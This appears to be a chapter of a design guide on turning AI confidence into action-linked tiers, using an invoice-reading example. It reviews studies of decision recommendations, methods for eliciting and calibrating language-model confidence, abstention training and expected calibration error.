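A 2011 change in Kentucky law comes close to a real test of attaching actions to tiers. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides whether to set money bail, a sum the person must post to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges in 2011 saw a risk level but not the points score behind it. The levels were low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) and high (14 to 24). The tiers and cut-offs stayed the same, but from June 2011 the law recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high risk.

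Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that didn't. Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

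Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can blame the legislature. So an instruction can change what people do without telling them anything new about the risk. In the invoice firm, a nervous clerk who used to check everything may stop checking items labeled "use", and may also let through one that looks odd, because a wrong payment is no longer the clerk's fault.

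A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration and enormous variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, which concerned money bail rather than incarceration. A rise in lenient decisions shows that judges followed the recommendation more often, but their decisions may not have been better.

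*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies at a Dutch hospital of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first, 79 anaesthetists were randomly assigned either to see each patient's predicted risk or to work as usual. According to *Impact of risk assessments on prophylactic antiemetic prescription* (2014), those who saw the risk gave twice as many preventive drugs, but 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% under usual care, which was not a significant difference.

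In the second study the hospital added a recommended treatment to the risk. Anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk an average of half a drug more than before, and this time fewer patients were sick. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports an odds ratio of 0.60 among 1,483 patients. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If 43% of patients would otherwise be sick, 0.60 brings this down to about 31%.)

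The second study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have improved in the meantime. Of its 42 anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have prompted them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the likely cause. In interviews and a survey, they found that using a bare probability took anaesthetists considerable effort, especially for decisions they normally make by intuition.

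### When the advice is wrong

People may follow bad instructions as well as good ones. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

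One group had no AI advice and showed no significant bias. The other groups saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers used either an unbiased version or one they had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

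| Effect on calling the police | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man is African-American (clinicians) | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Man is African-American (non-experts) | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Man is Muslim (clinicians) | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Man is Muslim (non-experts) | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
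| AI suggests police or flags violence (clinicians) | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
| AI suggests police or flags violence (non-experts) | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Biased recommendations biased both groups' decisions, while biased flags did not. But the last two rows show that people mostly ignored the flags. Suppose 30% of clinicians would call the police about a certain man without a suggestion to do so. A recommendation from the unbiased model would raise that to about 54%, while a flag would raise it to about 40%. Non-experts didn't respond significantly to flags from either model.

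Only the clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags and ignored the biased model's, as a designer would hope. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. They measured bias and adherence, not whether each decision was right, so the experiment can't show how many fewer good decisions people would make with the weaker format.

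The protection from bias is also less certain than the asterisks make it look. By the published confidence intervals, the difference between biased recommendations and biased flags is statistically significant for religion in both groups of participants, but not for race in either group. The difference in adherence to the biased model is much clearer.

### Later experiments

No direct replication with a current language model appears to exist, and later studies of related designs have had mixed results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to help doctors resist an AI's mistakes. They gave each of 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A panel of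 five experts had rated every treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, although the recommendation was often poor. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but not significantly better than physicians without advice (p = 0.077). Many seem to have followed part of the advice and changed the rest, for example by accepting the plan for fluids but adjusting the drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation still chose that exact plan much more often than unaided physicians did, with no significant difference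 between good and poor advice.

This doesn't contradict the crisis hotline experiment, because all three formats named treatments and none only described the risk. A physician can also improve a treatment plan by changing half of it, while someone choosing between the police and an ambulance can only accept or reject the advice.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied medical experts making time-critical decisions. An AI summary of the patient's information didn't significantly change their diagnostic accuracy, but adding a recommendation to the summary improved their decisions. This may be because the experts reconsidered when they disagreed with a recommendation, whereas with only a summary they could look for evidence that fitted their first idea.

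Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with advice from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations didn't change overall accuracy, but people needed less evidence before they said yes. Knowledge of the task didn't prevent this. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as those with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

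A lower standard of evidence isn't always worse, and participants without AI were very reluctant to say yes. But a firm that measures only its clerks' accuracy could miss a similar shift towards accepting more wrong readings and rejecting fewer right ones. At the invoice firm, the extra wrong readings would cost more than the firm saves by rejecting fewer right ones.

Following instructions too readily does more harm at some tiers than at others. A clerk who blindly obeys "check against the invoice" wastes at most 4 euros, because this is only a request for more evidence and not a final decision like "call the police". Blind obedience is more dangerous at the "use" tier, because nobody checks the output. If the invoice reader is overconfident about handwritten invoices, which come mostly from small suppliers, its uncaught errors will affect those suppliers.

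### Whose judgement the instruction contains

Turning "87%" into "check" requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and notes that many recommendations can fit the same prediction. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that recommendations can make a decision less the user's own. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter, Susan, uses a tool that recommends candidates, but she can't see how it weighs experience against other qualities. Susan makes the final choice, yet it partly reflects values she never endorsed. This is a problem even if the tool's facts are all correct, and even if the values built into it happen to match hers, because she doesn't know that they do.

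Zeiser considers three remedies. The designer can show users the values so they can endorse them, let users set the values themselves, or have the system describe the situation without recommending an action. Under the third, a system might label a mole "potentially cancerous" and leave the doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing.

The third remedy is weaker than it looks. Zeiser accepts that descriptions also depend on values, since developers choose what to measure and which data to use. Tiers raise a more direct problem, because a label like "potentially cancerous" also needs a cut-off. In the hotline experiment, one version of the system flagged violence in exactly the cases where the other recommended calling the police. Both versions used the same cut-off, but only the recommendation made clear that it was for deciding when to call the police.

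If a tier doesn't tell users what to do, they may have to guess at a judgement the designer has already made. Showing the probability instead avoids this only for users who know how bad each kind of error would be for them.

The seriousness of Zeiser's objection depends on whose values should count. An invoice clerk acts for the firm, and the manager has already decided how costly an error is, so an instruction takes little of the decision away from the clerk. But a tenant about to give notice bears the loss personally. The assistant can state its assumption to the tenant: "Check the lease first, because a wrong date could cost you two months' rent." It can also ask what the answer is for and set the cut-off accordingly.

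### How many tiers, and what to call them

A good default is one tier for each distinct action. Safety engineers have a similar rule for industrial alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, states that every alarm should be useful and relevant and have a defined response.

Suppose clerks can check an item against the invoice, which costs 4 euros and catches 80% of errors, or phone the supplier, which costs 12 euros and catches all of them. The cheapest policy is then to use items with confidence above 0.972, check those between 0.778 and 0.972, phone about those between 0.60 and 0.778, and redo the rest. The phone tier saves at most 2.29 euros per item, at a confidence of 0.714. If a call costs more than about 14.30 euros, phoning is never the cheapest action and the tier should be removed.

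Some evidence supports using more than two levels. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) cites research in which three-stage alarms, which indicate how likely a real problem is, could reduce the performance problems of on-off alarms. Operators don't respond to alarms the same way clerks respond to AI outputs, so this evidence supports having a middle tier but not any particular number of tiers.

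A tier's name should be an instruction a clerk can complete. "Review" is vague, while "check against the invoice" specifies what to compare. "Verified" would be a bad name for the top tier because nobody has verified the outputs in it, and one chatbot user in the interviews described earlier already believed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked.

For the bottom tier, "enter by hand" is a better label than "do not use" because it gives the clerk a next step. In the sepsis experiment, the group that saw options to avoid had the lowest score, and 23 participants wrote that they would rather have had a positive suggestion. Leaving the field blank also makes sense, so that a bad reading can't influence the clerk. This fits Apple's general advice to avoid showing low-confidence results.

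A designer can also build the check into the screen. When Apple's Photos app has lower confidence in a face match, it prompts the user to confirm the person before it shows more pictures. Invoice-reading software could show the clerk the printed total next to the total it extracted and prompt the clerk to confirm whether they match. Clerks may click "yes" out of habit, so the firm should still measure how many errors the check catches.

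### A number and a reason beside the label

Along with the instruction, the designer can show either the probability that the item is correct or the error rate for its tier, such as "About 1 in 50 of these is wrong." A tester can compare the tier's rate directly with the firm's records. Some people read a percentage as the share of a single answer that is accurate, but "1 in 50 of these" is hard to misread that way. The rate is only an average for the tier, though, so users who face different consequences from an error or have other evidence still need the item's probability.

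Rates are easier to compare when they share a denominator, as in "2 in 100" and "8 in 100" rather than "1 in 50" and "1 in 12". The designer must also choose between counting errors and counting successes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings about errors reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. One of its experiments compared stating the system's percentage of errors with stating its percentage of correct recommendations. Those percentages describe a whole system rather than a tier, but the findings give some reason to state the error rate, particularly for the "use" tier.

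A reason for doubt can show the clerk where to look. In Google's example of a running app, the warning "Be careful on your evening run" gives no reason. A better version adds that it is after 6pm and the app has no data on street lights, so the runner knows to check whether the route is lit. Kappen and colleagues also advise giving doctors the reasoning or research behind a prediction, so that they understand what the model takes into account.

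For an invoice, the reason should come from a check the software has run, such as whether the line items add up to the total. A language model asked why it is unsure may give a plausible reason unrelated to the error. When the instruction depends on the stakes, the label should list the stakes as the reason, as in the earlier example of a large payment.

Giving users reasons to accept an output requires more caution. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people's standard of evidence dropped most in the group that saw explanations and signs of uncertainty along with the recommendation. So it may be best to give reasons with "check" and "enter by hand" but not with "use".

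### Rewriting the labels on an invoice reader

The table shows a better set of tiers for the invoice firm than "high", "medium" and "low" in green, amber and red, with cut-offs at 90% and 60%. It uses the cut-offs calculated earlier for a check that finds every error. The error rates are examples, and the firm should replace them with rates from its own counts.

| Old label | New label | Confidence for new label | Text beside the new label |
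| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Use as read | 97.8% or more | About 1 in 100 of these is wrong. |
| Medium | Check against the invoice | 20% to 97.8% | About 8 in 100 of these are wrong. The line items don't add up to the total. |
| Low | Enter by hand | Below 20% | About 90 in 100 of these are wrong. The scan is too faint. |

Relabeling the tiers without moving the cut-offs wouldn't be enough, because some items in the old "high" tier are better checked than used as they are, and some in the old "low" tier are still worth checking rather than discarding.

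Some of these changes are better supported than others. The cut-offs follow from the costs. The studies in Kentucky and the Netherlands support adding an action, although neither involved clerks or language models. The sepsis experiment gives some support for saying what to do rather than what to avoid. The exact names, the shared denominator, the blank field and the choice of which tiers get a reason are matters of judgement.

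The firm should first test whether clerks still notice obvious mistakes in outputs labelled "use as read". It can put a few known errors into that tier, count how many the clerks catch, and correct the rest before it pays out any money.

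## Getting a confidence tier from a language model

The invoice reader's labels require a confidence for every item, which a language model doesn't produce unless the designer arranges for it. The designer can ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities it computes while writing, compare several answers to the same question, or train a separate program to predict errors.

### Asking the model

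The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt, such as "give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100". Researchers call the resulting number verbalized confidence. This method adds only a few words to the output and works with any model, including one the firm can reach only through a vendor's servers.

The confidence a language model states is often too high. *DirEAG* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found frequent overconfidence. But it also cites Tian and colleagues, who found that for chatbots trained on human feedback, stated numbers can be better calibrated than those researchers read from the model's internal probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts alone do not reliably remove the overconfidence.

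The number also depends on how the designer asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by rewording prompts. Stated confidence stayed very steady when only the request for an answer changed (0.986 on a robustness score), but was less steady (0.913) when the request for confidence changed, for example from "probability" to "certainty" or from numbers to worded levels. A designer who rewords the confidence request after testing therefore needs to test again.

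### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "2" can serve as the confidence in option 2. For an open question, the designer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) lists this method among several that use internal signals.

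Using the model's own probabilities adds very little computation, but not every vendor reveals them. They also apply to a particular wording. If a lease assistant could write either "60 days" or "two months", the probability may be split between the two phrases, so each looks doubtful even though their combined probability is high.

Raw token probabilities can need a large correction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on factual questions with four options. The best correction divided the model's raw scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. This lowers a 99% probability to about 57% if the other three options share the rest equally. The correction doesn't change how answers rank, and GPT-4o's ranking was good, with a discrimination score of 90%.

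### Comparing repeated answers

To measure agreement, the designer runs the same question several times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. If eight of ten runs give 60 days, the confidence is 80%. With longer answers, software first has to group the answers by meaning. One method, semantic entropy, uses a second model to check whether two answers imply each other, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

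*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes repeated sampling as calibrated but "not accessible". Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, because each run needs its own reasoning and answer. That may be too expensive for a free chatbot, but not for the invoice firm. If one run costs a cent, ten cost 10 cents, while a clerk's check costs 4 euros.

Agreement across ten runs is always a multiple of 10%, so it can't distinguish 97% from 98%, which fall on either side of the firm's 97.8% cut-off. Measuring a value like 98% takes about 50 runs. A model that misreads the same smudged digit the same way in every run will still show 100% agreement. One way to add information is to average the confidence stated in the runs that gave the majority answer, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does.

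### Training a separate predictor

A predictor needs a few thousand outputs that people have marked right or wrong. The designer trains a small program to tell the two apart using information recorded about each output. That information might be the language model's activations, which are the numbers inside its layers, or simpler facts such as scan quality and whether the line items add up. The trained program takes little compute to run. Most of the effort goes into marking the examples, and reading activations requires access to the inside of the model.

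Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee a better signal. Kumaran and colleagues used the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to predict whether its answer would be right. They got a discrimination score of 59%, about the same as the 62% from the model's corrected token probabilities.

A predictor may also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics together with a critic, a second network that predicts whether each answer will be right. On very hard mathematics problems, the critic's confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. On factual questions, which it hadn't been trained on, the gap was about 67 points.

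### What models do with a scale from 0 to 100

Many systems ask the model to state its confidence, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, because this is much easier than the alternatives. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, examined how models use that scale. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

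| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Accuracy at that value | Share covered by the top three values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

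The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. Most of the apparent precision is therefore false, because a model that outputs 95 has usually not compared it with 94 and 96. Dai and Wang found that two models placed more than 92% of their token probability on multiples of five. They suggest this is because those numbers are common in the training text.

If Gemini's result held for invoices, a firm that put every "100" in the "use" tier would get 21% of them wrong. The errors would cost an average of 42 euros an item, while checking would cost 8.20 euros an item.

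Dai and Wang then changed the scale and compared the results using meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Answers above a chosen confidence threshold count as "high confidence". The share of right answers that are high confidence and the share of wrong answers that are high confidence are each converted to a position on the standard bell curve, and meta-d′ is the first position minus the second. If 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones are high confidence, the positions are 1.28 and 0, so meta-d′ is 1.28. If the shares are equal, it is 0. Dividing meta-d′ by a similar measure of the information available in the task gives an efficiency ratio, where 1 means none of this information is lost.

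The table gives averages over seven models, the six above and an older one, Llama-3-8B.

| Scale | Values available | Meta-d′ | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale ranked first and the 0–5 scale last for every model. Dai and Wang cite research that puts the best number of categories for people at five to seven, so the clerk may need a different scale from the model.

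Asking for a number between 60 and 100 made things worse, even though models rarely go below 60. Their answers clustered even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Odd ranges such as 3 to 38 also did badly, and up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the range.

The ranking of scales is tentative. An answer counted as "high confidence" only if its score was above a threshold, set at either 0.9 or 0.95 of the way up the scale. On the 0–5 scale only a 5 qualifies, so the comparison can't show how well the lower steps separate answers. On the 0–100 scale, a 95 counts as high at the 0.9 threshold but low at the 0.95 threshold. The questions mostly had fixed options or numerical answers, and nobody has yet shown that the result extends to longer text.

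Some of the published figures also conflict. Gemini gave the highest possible value to about two-thirds of its answers, and these were barely more accurate than its answers overall (79% against 78%). Based on the paper's figures for each set of questions, Gemini's discrimination score can't be above about 62%, yet the paper reports 79%. The clustering is clear enough that an error of this kind wouldn't change that finding. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is smaller and needs to be independently replicated.

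### Assigning the tier afterwards

Dai and Wang tested only whole-number scales, not worded or action-linked tiers, but their 0–5 result is still evidence against asking a model directly for "high", "medium" or "low". The designer should ask for a score on a finer scale, such as 0–20, and let ordinary software assign the tier, because it is always possible to merge values later but not to split them.

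The software needs a table showing how accurate the items with each confidence mark are. To build it, the firm runs the reader on invoices whose contents it already knows and counts how often items with each mark are right. Suppose items marked 20 are right 99% of the time, those marked 19 are right 95% of the time and those marked 15 are right 70% of the time. With the firm's cut-offs at 97.8% and 20%, the software assigns the first group to "use" and the other two to "check", without showing the clerk the 0–20 scale.

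If no stated confidence value reaches 97.8% accuracy, the firm can't base a "use" tier on the model's stated confidence alone, however high the stated values are. It would have to add another signal, such as agreement between runs or a match with the purchase order.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that small open models, when simply asked for their confidence, rate nearly every answer at the top of the scale. Recalibrating those ratings can't recover which answers are more likely to be correct, though a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied ratings that are more useful.

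### Probability words

A designer might let the model choose its words, as OpenAI's default style does. This works only if the model and the reader attach similar probabilities to those words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions describes, ten times per expression. They compared the replies with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

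The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree among themselves about that word, and some take it to mean close to zero. When a model calls an error "unlikely", the reader may therefore infer a lower chance than the number the model gives that word.

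Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word, and later asked what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four small models, the average difference was more than 25 points, which is what a model would get by answering "50" every time.

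An average error of 4.5 points is fine for casual conversation, but it is about twice the width of the firm's "use" tier, which covers the top 2.2 points. The test also presented the words without surrounding statements. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same word a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true.

A model's wording can still carry useful information about its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites research by Tao and colleagues in which hedging language was often better calibrated than other methods that need only one answer and no access to the model's internals.

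Software can also choose the words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each question, measured how much they agreed, and looked up the matching phrase in a nine-level table. For example, "likely" covers 55% to 70% agreement, and "certain" covers anything above 90%. The researchers then trained the model on the hedged answers so that it could produce the right phrase in a single run instead of ten.

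They scored how well the hedges matched the level of agreement, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. An open model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.58 when simply asked to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. But because the training targets agreement rather than correctness, the model learns to call a mistake certain if all ten answers contain it.

### How well calibrated frontier models are

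AI companies publish little that a tier designer can use directly. No recent system card (the report a company issues with a new model) appears to include a table that compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at marking which of its answers to check. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led all tested models in factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but ranked 15th on a measure of how well models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

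The most recent calibration figures are for models from 2025. Wu and colleagues prompted several of them to give a confidence with each answer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy (points) | Discrimination score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 9.8 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 20.0 | 78.3% |
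| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 30.7 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 45.1 | 55.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidence was the least useful. Its gap is about what a model would get by claiming near certainty on every question. A designer could base tiers on GPT-5's confidence numbers after recalibrating them, but needs to repeat the measurement on each new version because later versions may not be as good.

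### Letting the model decide whether to answer

A model can act on its confidence, by answering or abstaining, instead of reporting it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models do this without special training. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

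The model's first-round confidence predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. By abstaining, it gave up right answers on 33.7% of the questions to avoid wrong ones on 22.9%, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

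Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes the abstention by altering Gemma 3's activations. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference on 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence affects whether the model abstains.

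Models are much worse at applying a threshold someone else sets. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right points. With a confidence of 80%, it would abstain half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 barely responded to the instruction, and the researchers had to generate 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. The leading models of late 2025 had similar trouble with the confidence targets described earlier, so a designer who wants a model to follow a target probably has to train it to do so.

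### Training for a score and training for a target

Wu and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. First they put a random target t in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, t/(1 − t), to wrong answers. The trained model abstained about equally often at every target, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then removed the target and trained the model to state a confidence p with each answer. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − p)² points and a wrong one lost p². A wrong answer lost 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. Under this rule, the model earned the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. On a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, its discrimination score rose from 71.5% to 90.2%. GPT-5's discrimination score was 70.6%, although it solved 68.0% of the problems and the small model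 solved only 39.5%.

The improvement partly carried over to factual questions. Discrimination on SimpleQA rose from 56.1% to 70.4%, but the model's stated confidence was still about 46 points away from its accuracy, which was under 6%.

Researchers disagreed about why training on targets had failed. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from mixing so many targets, while *Honesty over Accuracy* argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm.

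The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, then normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and normalizing leaves them unchanged. At t = 0.9 the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. Normalizing therefore removes the larger penalty, and with it most of what the model could learn about the target. Only groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

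He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The large penalties at high targets could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at those targets. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the abstention rate now rose from about 19% at a target of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore serve many targets, although its accuracy at the 0.9 target was short of 90%.

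### A score with a cut-off, or a target in the prompt

He and colleagues also compared their models with models trained to report a score. For those models, software withheld any answer whose score was below the target. The table shows results for all the questions pooled, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target. With a target of t, a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t points and an abstention earns none.

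| Model size | Method | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Average points per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | Score with a cut-off | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion parameters | Target in the prompt | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters | Score with a cut-off | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion parameters | Target in the prompt | 0.1 | 0.261 |

The target method kept closer to the required accuracy at both model sizes. It earned more points with the larger model but fewer with the smaller one, which scored below zero on three of the eight tests and would have done better on those by never answering. The pooled results hide some bad failures. On a test of obscure facts, both methods with the larger model fell short of the required accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average, and getting every answer wrong would have meant a shortfall of 45.

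The target method also allows finer control. When He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, the abstention rate changed smoothly. The model that reported scores used only multiples of 0.1, so a cut-off of 97.8% would accept only the answers it scored at 1.0. But they trained the target method with targets up to 0.90 and tested it up to 0.95, so it is unknown whether it would work at 97.8%.

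For tiers, a score with cut-offs usually works better than a target. A target splits outputs into two groups, but the invoice firm has three. With targets, the firm would have to run each item twice, at 97.8% and at 20%, and the model might inconsistently answer at 97.8% but abstain at 20%. Customers with different error costs would need further runs. With a score, the firm runs each item once and can apply as many cut-offs as it likes.

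A score is also easier to correct. If items scored at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the software can treat 0.9 as 0.8. If a model misses its target, the firm can try setting a higher one, but it can't tell whether the model's confidence estimate was wrong or the model failed to follow the instruction. When the model abstains, the clerk doesn't get a reading that would often have been worth checking.

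Putting a target in the prompt makes more sense when there are only two actions and nobody can add software around the model, as when someone types a question into an ordinary chatbot. It also suits tasks where just seeing a wrong draft does harm, because the model withholds the draft.

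## How coarse tiers hide miscalibration and how to test for it

The software assigns tiers using the average accuracy of past readings with the same score. But an average can be almost exactly right even when the confidence is wrong for every item in it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose the invoice firm's "use" tier holds 1,000 items, 800 from printed invoices and 200 from handwritten ones. On printed invoices, the reader's stated confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.995. On handwritten invoices, its stated confidence is 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.92. For the whole tier, the average stated confidence is 0.983 and the accuracy is 0.980, a gap of only 0.003. But the reader is underconfident by 0.015 on printed invoices and overconfident by 0.075 on handwritten ones. The average size of these errors, weighted by the number of items, is 0.027, nine times the gap for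 the whole tier.

Errors that cancel out in a tier's average still cost money. At the costs used earlier (200 euros for an uncaught error, 4 for a check and 20 for redoing an item), using all 1,000 items unchecked lets 20 errors through and costs 4,000 euros. Checking only the 200 handwritten items costs 1,120, including rework, and the four errors left among the printed items cost 800, for a total of 1,920. A firm that knows only the tier's overall accuracy can't find this saving, and it will use everything unchecked because checking everything would cost 4,400.

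### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

Both 0.98 and 0.995 fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so the expected calibration error of the invoice tier is 0.003. An extra boundary at 0.99 would put the printed and handwritten items in separate bins and raise the error to 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.075, or 0.027. The problem can be worse with language models, because they give a few high values, such as 95 or 100, for most answers. Nearly all answers can then fall in the top bin, where the measure does little more than compare average confidence with average accuracy.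 Wide tiers also make it easier for errors to cancel. The firm's "check" tier runs from 20% to 97.8%, and the "uncertain" class in genetics is similarly wide.

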